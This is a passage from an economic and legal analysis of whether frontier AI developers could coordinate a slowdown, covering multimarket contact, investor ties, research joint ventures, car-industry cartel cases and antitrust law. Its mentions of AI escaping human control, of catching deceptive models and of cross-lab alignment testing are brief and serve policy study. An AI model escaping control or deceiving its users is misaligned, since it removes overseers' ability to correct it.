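| Both markets, linked | 2.86 | 2.65 |

Restraint fails in the slow market if that market is treated separately. It holds in both markets if a breach in either ends cooperation in both, because restraint is worth 0.43 more than cheating in the fast market and only 0.22 less in the slow one. *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information* (Thomas 1998) has an equivalent example, with minimum discount factors of 0.5 and 0.707 for the separate markets and 0.618 for the pair. A firm would gain more by cheating in the slow market first and in the fast one a period later, so that rivals discovered both breaches at once, than by cheating in both from the start. But this is worth 2.80, still slightly less than restraint.

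Pacing resembles the slow market because a hidden breach may take months to discover, whereas rivals notice most price cuts quickly. But firms also need something to lose in the fast market. If Google and Meta already compete as hard as they can for advertisers, neither can threaten to compete harder. To use advertising as a threat, they would first have to compete less hard for advertisers, which would cost advertisers money and could break antitrust law.

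Meeting in several markets can also help firms cooperate when each is stronger in a different market. In the earlier example, the leader with the better model needed a discount factor of at least 0.75 to keep to an equal split of customers. If each firm leads in one of two such markets and they link the two, the minimum falls to about 0.63. If each also stays out of the market where the other leads, it falls to 0.5. *Collusion at the Extensive Margin* (Byford and Gans, 2014) studies cartels whose members cooperate by staying out of one another's markets.

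Two firms that also compete in a second market can sustain collusion with a third firm that doesn't. Three firms with equal shares of a price-setting market each need a discount factor of at least 0.67 to keep colluding, so at 0.65 they would all cheat. If the third firm gets 35% of the market, it no longer gains by cheating. The other two can accept 32.5% each if cheating would also lose them their profits in the second market, which only they share. Similarly, an agreement among Google, Meta and Anthropic might have to offer Anthropic better terms, such as a shorter wait between models, because the other two couldn't threaten it in another market.

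### False alarms that spread

Linking markets also lets a breakdown in cooperation spread from one market to another. Thomas imagines two markets that each have a 25% chance of a slump that looks like cheating and ends cooperation. Cooperation collapses in both markets 6% of the time if firms treat them separately, but 44% of the time if a slump in either market ends cooperation in both.

Firms could instead overlook a bad result in one market and retaliate fully only when results are bad in both. But a firm could then cheat in one market and blame bad luck, expecting good results in the other. The lenient rule therefore works only if slumps are common enough that a cheating firm can't count on the other market doing well.

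That is a problem for an AI agreement, which would link pacing, where false alarms are likely, to a market with visible prices. In Thomas's model, such a link adds nothing if the market with false alarms could already sustain some cooperation alone. If it couldn't, a link may help, but not when false alarms are very common. Developers would probably need good evaluators before they could safely risk their other businesses.

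### Evidence from airlines

Airlines are a good test because the same few companies compete on hundreds of routes. Evans and Kessides (1994), in *Living by the "Golden Rule"*, studied the 1,000 largest domestic routes in the United States and found higher fares where the carriers also met on many other routes. Fares were about 5% higher on a route at the 75th percentile of such contact than on one at the 25th. Industry experts had described a "golden rule" under which airlines avoid starting a price war on one route for fear of retaliation on others.

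Ciliberto and Williams repeated the analysis in *Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?* with fares from 2006 to 2008, and found that the same increase in contact went with 3% higher fares. Most of their other estimates ranged from under 1% to 8.5%. In one version they found lower fares with more contact, but that version counted routes with a single airline, where fares tend to be high, as having no contact.

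They also estimated how closely each pair of airlines cooperated, on a scale from 0 (full competition) to 1 (setting fares like a single company). American and JetBlue, which met on 84 routes, scored 0.06, while American and Delta, which met on 855, scored 0.86. Extra contact had little effect on pairs that already cooperated almost fully.

It is less certain that contact causes the high fares. Airlines that meet often tend to be large, established carriers, which may have similar costs and choose the same profitable routes. Ciliberto and Williams tried to separate these explanations using the number of airport gates each airline leased. This number affects where an airline flies but changes slowly in response to fares, because many leases run for more than 20 years. This method produced their largest estimates, 6.5% and 8.5%. But an airline with many gates may be able to keep competitors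 out of an airport, which would raise fares without cooperation.

*Estimating the Strategic Effect of Multi-Market Contact* (Eizenberg, Shilian and Blanga, 2023) reports that most studies of other industries, including banking, cement and mobile phones, have also found weaker competition where firms meet more often. But in the Israeli markets for packaged hummus and instant coffee, which the same two companies lead, it estimated that contact could raise their prices and profits by less than one percentage point. Smaller competitors limited what the two could charge, and their strengths did not balance across the two markets. AI developers also face limits from smaller competitors, and their strengths do not balance across markets either.

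### Where AI developers meet

The table lists companies with a large business in each market outside AI models. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia appear because they have invested in frontier developers.

| Market | Frontier developers or their parent companies | Major investors |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Google, SpaceX | Amazon, Microsoft |
| AI chips | Google | Nvidia, Amazon |
| Search | Google | Microsoft |
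| Advertising | Google, Meta | Amazon, Microsoft |
| Consumer devices | Google, Meta | Amazon, Microsoft |

Five frontier developers make ten pairs, but only two meet on a large scale outside AI. Google and Meta compete in advertising and devices, and Google and SpaceX both rent out computing power. OpenAI has begun moving into search and advertising but still depends on its AI models, and Anthropic sells little besides AI models.

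Google has the most profit outside AI for rivals to attack, but Amazon and Microsoft, its strongest competitors in cloud computing and search, would have to join in the punishment. Google's other businesses also protect it, since they could pay for a long price war in AI. A specialized lab has almost no profits outside AI, so rivals would have to punish it in AI or through something it needs, such as computing power.

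### Who invests in and supplies whom

Ties of ownership and supply connect these companies much more closely than competition in other markets does.

- **Amazon and Anthropic.** Amazon had already invested $8 billion when it added $5 billion in April 2026, with up to $20 billion more to come, Anthropic (2026) announced. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic will spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years, and that Amazon sells Claude to its own cloud customers.
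- **Google and Anthropic.** Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* (2026) described an investment that came with 5 gigawatts of computing power, even though Google develops competing models.
- **Microsoft and OpenAI.** Microsoft remains OpenAI's most important backer, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*.
- **Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic.** In November 2025 Microsoft promised Anthropic up to $5 billion and Nvidia promised up to $10 billion. AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview* also lists a $30 billion commitment to Microsoft's cloud.
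- **Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI.** Amazon has agreed to invest billions in OpenAI and sells it cloud services, according to Jing, who worked on a US Federal Trade Commission study of such partnerships. Nvidia owns stakes in both OpenAI and Musk's AI business, and supplies chips to the industry.
- **SpaceX and Anthropic.** Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can cancel, according to Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. InterCapital puts the notice period at 90 days.

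### How these ties can soften rivalry

A company that owns part of a rival loses money on that stake when it takes the rival's customers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) gives the stakes Amazon and Google are expected to hold in Anthropic after its share sale. If Google took business worth $1 billion in profit from Anthropic, it would lose $137 million through its 13.7% stake.

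A stake in a rival also makes restraint easier to sustain, but only for the owner. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each developer got 3 if both held back and 4 if it raced alone. Suppose A owns 13.7% of B. A then gets 3.41 from joint restraint, because it receives part of B's 3, but racing alone still brings it 4, because B earns nothing in that case. A's critical discount factor falls from 0.33 to 0.21, and a one-third stake would remove A's temptation to race alone. B's critical discount factor stays at 0.33 because B owns none of A.

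Google and Amazon can't easily use their stakes to slow Anthropic down either. Their shares generally carry no votes. The founders' company has 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, according to Anthropic's registration statement, and an independent trust can elect a majority of the directors.

In *Collusive Conduct in Duopolies*, Parker and Roller studied American mobile phone markets, where regulators had licensed two companies in each area. They linked high prices both to contact between the companies across several markets and to cross-ownership.

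Supply contracts may also reduce rivalry. Jing argues that SpaceX might avoid competing directly with Anthropic because it earns so much from Anthropic. If Musk's AI business broke a pacing agreement, Anthropic could punish SpaceX by cancelling the contract, which brings in $15 billion a year. This threat is weak while Anthropic is short of computing power, but it should become more credible once new capacity from Google and Broadcom starts to arrive, which Anthropic (2026) expects from 2027.

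Suppliers may also help expose a breach. Jing points out that a company providing computing power can learn when its customers schedule training runs. This information is useful for enforcing an agreement, but SpaceX, as a supplier, could also pass it to its own AI developers.

### How investors can feed the race

Gentler competition for customers need not slow development. An investor that also sells computing power may profit from a race that hurts the developers it has invested in. Suppose Anthropic spends an extra $1 billion on computing power to keep up with rivals and gains no revenue from it. Amazon, with a 14.7% stake, would lose $147 million through its shares. If Amazon supplied all of that computing power at a 30% margin (an invented figure), it would earn $300 million. An investor that supplies all the computing power gains from such wasteful spending whenever its profit margin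 is larger than its stake.

But Amazon also has a reason to support a pause, because a disaster could wipe out its stake in Anthropic, which would be worth about $220 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Suppose a six-month pause at Anthropic stopped Amazon's sales to it, which average about $10 billion a year under their agreement. At the same 30% margin, Amazon would lose $1.5 billion in profit, plus about $0.6 billion as its share of the pause's $4 billion cost to Anthropic. The pause would pay for itself for Amazon if it cut the chance of Anthropic's ruin by about one percentage point, about three and a half times the cut Anthropic would need. Amazon would lose less if it rented the idle chips to someone else, but a developer that hadn't agreed to pause might take them.

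Financing terms can also make a pause more expensive. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reported that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, which a pause could cause Anthropic to miss. The Broadcom notes cover chip rent, and their interest is added to the debt instead of being due in cash, so the full amount would grow to about $65 billion if left unpaid for five years. Anthropic could probably survive a missed target, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted $131 billion on hand before the share sale. He also read the filing as ruling out unilateral pacing measures by Anthropic, except for embedded evaluators.

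Investors could instead write terms that reward restraint, for example by releasing money when an evaluator confirms that a developer has kept its promises. An investor with a stake in only one developer would hesitate, because that developer might fall behind. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have less reason to hesitate, since each has backed both OpenAI and Anthropic and could attach the same condition to both.

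## Research joint ventures and agreements to limit research

Rival firms sometimes do research together while still competing for customers. They may do this to increase what they discover, by pooling staff and results, or to limit it, by agreeing not to outdo one another. An AI slowdown would ideally increase research on safety and limit research on capabilities.

### When joint control raises research

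*Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) provides the standard model. Two firms first choose how much research to do, then how much to produce. Research lowers a firm's cost of making each unit. Research that cuts one firm's unit cost by 1 also cuts its rival's by β, although the rival pays nothing for it. The spillover, β, lies between 0 and 1.

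A firm produces more when its own cost falls and less when its rival's cost falls. The first effect is twice as strong in this model, so one unit of research by firm A changes firm B's output in proportion to

2β − 1.

A firm deciding alone ignores how its research affects the other firm, but firms that choose research jointly to maximize their combined profit take that effect into account. If β is below one-half, A's research hurts B, so the firms do less research when they decide together. If β is above one-half, A's research helps B, so they do more.

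The table applies the formulas to a market where the price is 100 minus total sales. Unit costs start at 60, and a firm must spend x² to cut its own unit cost by x.

| Spillover | Research by each firm if they decide separately | Research by each firm if they decide jointly | Price if separate | Price if joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.5 | 6.3 | 65 | 68 |
| 50% | 8.9 | 8.9 | 64 | 64 |
| 80% | 7.0 | 12.5 | 65 | 58 |

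Joint control raises each firm's profit from 197 to 212 in the first row and from 259 to 278 in the last. Customers gain only in the last row. In the first row, they lose about 112 while the two firms together gain about 29, so the cut in research benefits society only if it prevents harm worth at least about 80. The model includes no such harm, and without it even the arrangement that produces the most research produces less than would be best for society.

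Firms that cooperate on research may also be tempted to fix output. With an 80% spillover, they would then do even more research (15.1 each), because they would keep more of the gain. But the price would be 66, slightly higher than with no cooperation at all.

Either kind of research agreement is also vulnerable to cheating. A firm cheats by doing more research than agreed when the spillover is low and less when it is high. If a breach takes one period to discover and ends the agreement for good, the critical discount factor is about 0.52 in both the first and last rows.

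### Sharing results without sharing decisions

Firms can share their results, decide their research spending together, or do both. *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels* (Kamien, Muller and Zang, 1992) compared these arrangements with separate research. An R&D cartel sets its members' spending jointly but doesn't require them to share results. The next table applies d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's formulas to the four arrangements, with a spillover of 100% when firms share everything and 20% otherwise.

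| Arrangement | Research by each firm | Total fall in each firm's unit cost | Profit of each firm | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate research | 10.5 | 12.6 | 197 | 65 |
| Joint spending only (an R&D cartel) | 6.3 | 7.6 | 212 | 68 |
| Shared results only | 5.7 | 11.4 | 261 | 66 |
| Shared results and joint spending | 16.0 | 32.0 | 320 | 52 |

When firms share results but choose their spending separately, each can rely on the other's discoveries, so both do less research. Kamien and colleagues found that this leads to less technological improvement and higher prices than separate research. *Competing Research Joint Ventures* (Kamien and Zang, 1993) notes that firms that share results and set their spending jointly charge lower prices and earn higher profits than firms that do only one of these or neither.

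### Safety and capability research

In a 1990 correction to their paper, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin suggested that general research spills over more than applied development does. Much AI safety research is general. A method for catching a model that deceives its users, for example, probably works on rivals' models too. But a more capable model takes customers from rivals. Joint control should therefore increase safety research and reduce capability research, which is what supporters of a slowdown want.

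But rivals can copy capability research too. If they captured more than half of its benefit this way, developers would do more of it if they decided jointly than if they decided separately. Efforts to stop rivals from copying models therefore protect the leaders' revenue and also make it more likely that developers would gain from restraining capability research together.

Some research, such as teaching a model to follow instructions reliably, improves both safety and capabilities. Suppose 90% of such a project's safety benefit spills over, but only 20% of its capability benefit. If the benefits are half safety and half capability, the average spillover is 55%, and joint control would slightly increase the work. If they are three-quarters capability, the average is about 38%, and joint control would reduce the work, including the part that makes models safer.

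An agreement that limited only capability research would require classifying projects as capability or safety research, and developers could relabel capability work as safety work. A cap on computing power for all research would avoid that problem but also restrict safety work.

### How SEMATECH's members behaved

Fourteen American chipmakers that were losing ground to Japanese competitors formed SEMATECH, a research consortium, in 1987. Each member had to contribute 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. The government paid about half of the annual budget of roughly $200 million. More than half of the 400 technical staff were on loan from members. SEMATECH could not sell chips, and it didn't restrict members' own research.

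Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, considered two explanations of what the SEMATECH consortium did. Members' total research spending should have risen if the consortium committed them to research they would otherwise have left to one another, and fallen if it spared them from duplicating work. They used data on 71 chip companies from 1970 to 1993, six of them SEMATECH members. The results support the second explanation, since membership reduced research spending by 1 to 1.8 percentage points of sales compared with non-members, or about $300 million a year across the industry.

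The evidence that SEMATECH reduced its members' research spending is not very strong. Members spent a larger share of sales on research after 1987 than before, but the share rose much more at other companies. The National Academies' *SEMATECH Revisited* described the estimated effect as small and only marginally significant. Companies also chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the study couldn't measure.

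A joint AI safety laboratory might similarly let developers do the same safety work for less money and spend the savings on capabilities. To increase total safety work, the members would also need to promise a minimum of their own safety research. Dues would have to be compulsory, because otherwise each member could leave the others to pay for the laboratory. If dues had been 1% of revenue with no maximum, Anthropic would have owed $170 million for the third quarter of 2026.

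Keeping members in a research consortium may be difficult even if the research is useful. Intel contributed about $17 million a year to SEMATECH and believed that membership saved it $200 million to $300 million through better production. But three members had left by 1993, complaining that SEMATECH had moved from developing manufacturing processes to giving grants to equipment makers.

### When research partners collude

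A research venture gives rivals a legitimate reason to meet, and they may use the meetings to fix prices. Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts (2014), in *Collusion Through Joint R&D*, looked for signs of this in the market shares of companies that had registered their ventures under an American law offering some antitrust protection. Members should expand and gain market share if the venture only lowers their costs, but lose share to companies outside it if they use it to restrict output.

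Research ventures between companies that didn't compete with each other raised their members' market shares, while large networks of direct competitors lowered them. In a 2010 draft, Duso and colleagues estimated that the risk of collusion begins when a network includes about 18% of a company's direct competitors. Each of the five American frontier developers has four rivals in the group, so a venture with just one of them would include 25% of its direct competitors. The 18% threshold is an average across very different industries, but it suggests regulators would have reason to watch any joint AI laboratory.

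In *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?*, Sovinsky (2021) used a policy change to test for collusion. In 1993 the US Justice Department made it easier for the first company that confessed to a cartel to escape prosecution. This made collusion riskier but didn't change the benefits of research. If companies joined ventures only for research, they should have kept joining at the same rate. Instead, the probability of joining fell by 41% among computer and chip makers, 34% among telecommunications companies and 33% among oil refiners. Sovinsky chose these industries because they had a history of antitrust cases, so the effect may be weaker elsewhere.

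Joint research could also help AI developers keep a pacing agreement. Several theorists cited by Duso and colleagues argue that shared research gives members something to lose if they break a price agreement. Similarly, a developer that broke a pacing agreement could lose access to a joint safety laboratory, if its partners were willing to exclude it.

### The smog case

American carmakers worked together on pollution control in the 1950s and 1960s with the federal government's encouragement. In 1955 they signed an agreement to license their pollution-control patents to one another. In 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, accusing them of "hindering and delaying" pollution-control devices from as early as 1953, according to Time's *Autos cooperation or conspiracy*.

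The government claimed the companies had conspired to eliminate competition in developing and installing the devices, and in buying patents from outsiders. *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), the opinion of the federal court in Los Angeles, describes how the case ended. A grand jury had investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone. The government and the companies negotiated a settlement over eight months, and the judge approved it in October 1969. Several states and cities objected because they wanted to sue for triple damages, and a trial or an admission of guilt would have helped them. The carmakers refused to admit liability. The judge ordered the Justice Department to keep the grand jury's evidence so that people seeking damages could ask for it.

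The settlement barred the companies from sharing confidential emissions technology and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). The court loosened these terms in its *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), which still banned agreements to delay pollution devices but allowed lawful joint research. It also required the carmakers to license the patents covered by the 1955 agreement free of charge to anyone who asked.

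The case never went to trial, so the government never had to prove how long the carmakers had delayed anything, but the economic theory makes the charge plausible. A company that must license its inventions to every rival can't use them to win customers, so it has less reason to invent. The same is true when companies share results but pay for their research separately.

### The German carmakers' tanks

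Many diesel cars spray a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. A larger tank lets the car use more fluid between refills to clean its exhaust more thoroughly. From June 2009 to October 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group coordinated the size of these tanks and the distance a car could travel between refills, according to the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021). They also exchanged estimates of how much fluid cars would use.

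BMW, Volkswagen and Daimler had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required. By agreeing on tank sizes, they removed the uncertainty about whether a rival would do so, according to a European Commission statement quoted by DieselNet. The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total, the first time it had punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development. Competition Intelligence's *Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition in emission cleaning* (2021) reports that Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel.

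BMW Group's *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* points out that BMW built tanks much larger than agreed. That was no defence, because the Commission considered the agreement illegal whether or not anyone carried it out, as Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* explains.

The Commission's competition department also told the carmakers which of their other joint work it saw no reason to take action against. The last column of the table lists possible rough equivalents in AI.

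| What the carmakers did together | Response | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Developed software to control the dose of fluid | No objection | Building shared testing tools |
| Set minimum quality requirements for parts | No objection, because each company could demand more | A minimum safety standard |
| Prepared a common position on future laws | No objection, if they didn't use it to coordinate their conduct | Joint proposals to Congress |
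| Agreed on tank sizes and refill distances | Illegal | Agreeing to do no more safety work than the standard requires |

### How a slowdown compares with the car cases

An AI slowdown would resemble the car cases because competitors would again agree not to outdo one another on technology. Customers would wait longer for better products, including some that would benefit the public, such as AI that could speed up medical research.

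The main difference is which technology the companies restrict. The carmakers held back equipment that made their products less harmful, while AI developers would hold back capabilities they consider dangerous. Each developer could still do more safety work than its rivals. The carmakers also had no comparable danger to avoid by going slowly, whereas AI developers say publicly that racing could cause a disaster.

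A common safety standard could resemble the car cases more than a slowdown does. If developers agreed to treat the standard as a maximum, they would no longer try to exceed it. Amodei says developers copy each other's responsible practices to attract recruits, and the agreement would stop that. Developers could also agree not to tell regulators that stricter safeguards were practical. The American settlement addressed similar coordination by stopping the carmakers from presenting a united front, though it accused no one of lying.

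The car cases also show a limit to the prediction that joint control increases safety research, which holds when the benefits reach other developers. Cleaner exhaust mostly benefited people who breathed the air, while a carmaker that reduced its cars' pollution could take customers from its rivals or prompt regulators to demand the same from everyone. One company's progress therefore threatened the others' profits, even if they could easily copy the invention. AI developers acting together would probably do more to prevent a disaster that could shut down their industry, but they might do less about harms that fall mainly on other people, such as fraud committed with their models.

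### What AI developers have done together

AI developers have so far cooperated mostly on testing and security. In a 2025 pilot, OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated the alignment of each other's models. Felstead argues that such testing can find problems a single laboratory would overlook. A rival also has more reason than an in-house team to look for faults, though it may exaggerate the ones it finds.

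Felstead lists several ways laboratories could go further: reporting accidents and near-misses to each other, lending computing power for safety work, or building models together for testing. Accident reports should be the easiest to share, because they can save every developer from repeating a mistake without revealing much about how to build a better model.

The largest joint project has been Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026. Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos Preview too good at finding security flaws to release publicly without danger. Anthropic instead gave access to more than 40 companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, on condition that they use the model only to find and fix flaws in important software. The companies also share what they learn.

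Madhavi Singh warned in ProMarket that Glasswing could break antitrust law. Google can use the model to secure its browser, for example, while smaller competitors can't. Singh also feared that the exchange of technical information among members could spread to commercial matters, and suggested that the members ask the Justice Department to review the arrangement. OpenAI and Meta were not members.

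Most of the members Singh names don't train frontier models, so Glasswing is closer to the ventures between non-competitors that Duso and colleagues found mostly harmless. For the same reason, it is weak evidence that frontier developers can restrain one another. Anthropic held back its own model, and Google could join without slowing down.

In *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, Abbott (2026) wants American regulators to presume that joint safety testing and early-stage AI research are lawful. Abbott, a former general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission, argues that companies will abandon useful projects if they can't tell what the law allows. He would still treat plain agreements to limit output as suspect, so his proposal would help developers test models together more than it would help them slow down.

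None of these projects commits developers to an agreed level of safety spending. Sharing findings without such a commitment could give each developer less reason to do its own safety research. Developers could avoid this if each promised a minimum share of its computing power to safety research. Embedded evaluators could check the amount against internal records, although they would have to judge which projects counted as safety research.

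## What talking adds and what antitrust law allows

A joint promise on safety research, like a joint pause, works only if each developer expects the others to keep it. When racing and pacing are both equilibria, as they can be in Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers that would all rather pace still have to coordinate on pacing. Talking is the obvious way to do that, but antitrust law makes competitors wary of it.

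### What talk achieves in experiments

With payoffs like those in van Huyck and colleagues' game, one of five developers would hold back only if it were at least about 84% sure that each of the others would too. A conversation that raised its confidence in each of them from 70% to 90% would therefore lead it to hold back instead of racing.

A developer also needs a reason to believe what its rivals say. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that a player may promise to cooperate even when it doesn't plan to, if it gains from the others' cooperation whether or not it cooperates itself. A developer that meant to race, for example, would still want its rivals to pause so that it could take their customers. Promises are therefore easier to believe when evaluators can check them.

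Even unchecked talk works surprisingly well in the laboratory. Fonseca and Normann compared price-setting markets of two, four, six and eight sellers, with and without a chat window. The gain from talking was largest in medium-sized groups, and five developers fall in the middle of the range tested. Pairs could often collude without talking. Sellers used the chat to agree on prices and settle disputes, and they continued to collude after the experimenters switched it off.

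David Cooper and Kai-Uwe Kühn studied which messages help people collude in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* (2014). Pairs of players set prices and then played a second stage in which they could punish each other. When players could send only simple messages and couldn't say how they would respond to cheating, collusion rose briefly and then collapsed. Collusion recovered when players could chat freely. Explicit threats to punish cheating were by far the most effective messages.

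Cooper and Kühn also let some pairs talk again before the second stage. This increased collusion, apparently because victims scolded cheats in strong terms. In theory it should have weakened collusion, because a cheat can talk the victim out of punishing them. Executives may be harder to shame than experimental subjects, but a public accusation from a rival could deter people from joining a developer.

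### Agreements and parallel conduct

The most useful thing one developer could tell another is probably "we will pause if you do, and race if you don't", but that statement would also be strong evidence against both of them in an antitrust case.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing each agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. A few kinds, including price-fixing and limits on output, are illegal per se, so courts condemn them without hearing any justification.

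Companies violate section 1 only if they have an agreement. They may watch one another and act alike, even if customers pay as much as they would to a cartel. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an agreement, because parallel conduct alone could equally come from separate decisions. Tacit collusion is therefore legal, but it rarely works among five firms, and the law forbids most of the talk that would make it work.

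Courts also refuse to enforce illegal contracts. If a pause agreement broke the Sherman Act, no judge would order a defector to give up the escrow deposit described earlier, and the trustee could be in legal trouble too.

### Whether a coordinated pause would be legal

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that a court could treat a coordinated pause as a limit on output and condemn it automatically. Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a defence. An engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that low prices would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) as a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good for the public.

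There are also good arguments for allowing a pause. Felstead accepts that AI may be different, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from the companies, and a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause that begins when a model fails a safety test. Developers could argue that a pause is less like an ordinary cut in output because they would keep selling their existing models, though the German carmakers' case shows that regulators can also punish limits on technical progress.

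Much depends on the design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models until somebody fixes the problem. Felstead compares several versions:

- **Each developer decides for itself whether to pause.** This carries little legal risk because nobody has agreed to anything.
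- **Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor.** This is easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.
- **The developers promise one another to pause.** This carries the most risk. Commitments, notices, verification and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, and they also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

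The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) collected the views of antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One thought the rule of reason could already handle legitimate cooperation, and warned that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another cited the engineers' case and objected to weighing safety against competition at all, because regulators might then have to weigh every other social goal too.

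Plaintiffs who win an antitrust suit collect three times their damages, and each member of a conspiracy is liable for the whole amount. If a six-month pause made Anthropic's services worth 5% less to customers who would pay $34 billion over that time, the damages would be $1.7 billion, or $5.1 billion after tripling. That is more than the $4 billion estimated earlier as the cost of the pause itself. State attorneys general could also sue, whatever the federal government thought of the pause.

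This fear already seems to discourage milder cooperation. The head of the Frontier Model Forum testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter the copying of their models, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026). The International Center for Law & Economics noted that OpenAI and Anthropic tested only publicly released models when they evaluated each other's work in 2025. But companies that want an antitrust exemption have a reason to exaggerate such fears. Just Security's contributors, whose institute advised on a bill to grant one, acknowledged that personal rivalries may also discourage cooperation.

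### Buist v. Anthropic

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent subscribers nationwide. They allege that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would require, and that this made subscriptions less valuable. They seek triple damages and an injunction.

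The complaint relies on public statements and press reports. It describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. Stan reports that the complaint also cites Amodei's statement that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman's later statement that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs argue that these statements show the companies knew the risk and went ahead anyway.

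Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs don't object to companies slowing down individually. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation. These concessions make the suit look reasonable but also give the companies a defence.

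The case has at least three weaknesses. Nobody has pointed to an agreed speed, date or penalty, and agreeing with an essay is not a promise to act on it. The slowdowns also look like separate decisions, since OpenAI's training pause came before the essay and Anthropic's delay came in November. Finally, subscribers would have to show that they lost something, even though METR estimates that Anthropic's progress had sped up at the time.

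The plaintiffs' best evidence is probably a mid-September remark by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, who confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Those talks pose much less legal risk to the companies if they covered only testing and security than if they covered the pace of AI development. The plaintiffs can't find out what was discussed unless the case lasts long enough for them to demand internal documents.

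By early December, no ruling on the merits of the case had been reported. The companies' first real chance to end it is a motion to dismiss under the *Twombly* standard. Even if they win, the suit shows that public discussion of pacing can quickly lead to litigation.

### The request for an exemption

In his essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between the labs "or at least enable" them. Three days later, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He feared the regulations would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Ferguson was giving his personal opinion, but Law360 later attributed a similar view to the administration in *Trump Admin Calls AI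 Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. It also reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

Congress already had a narrower proposal, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), or CATS Act, which Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced on 23 July and Google supported. It would let companies share information about listed security risks and agree to delay developing or releasing AI to reduce those risks. The list includes AI that escapes human control and AI that improves itself in a way that makes escape substantially more likely, so the bill could cover much of what Amodei wants.

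The bill would require companies to notify the Justice Department before any joint delay, describing the risk and the limits they planned. If sued, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and almost entirely for security reasons. That could be difficult, because a slowdown can also save money and protect the leading company's position. The department could still ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the overall risk, for instance by letting a Chinese developer take the lead.

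*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. But no exemption was in force when the Buist plaintiffs sued, and in mid-November the Chamber's experts were still debating whether to create one. The AIP's legislative tracker, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), lists no action on the Senate bill beyond its introduction.

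### Lawful ways to coordinate

Companies can do some joint safety work without an exemption. The lawyer Evan Miller thinks they have more room for it than the debate over a waiver suggests, as he explains in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. The table compares the main routes and includes the CATS Act in case it passes.

| Route | How much coordination it permits | Whether it supplies enforcement |
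|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research and testing, but not general limits on members' own research | Only the venture's own contract |
| Agency review letter | Whatever plan the agency has decided not to challenge | No |
| Standards body | A minimum safety standard that companies can exceed | Only if customers or insurers insist on certification |
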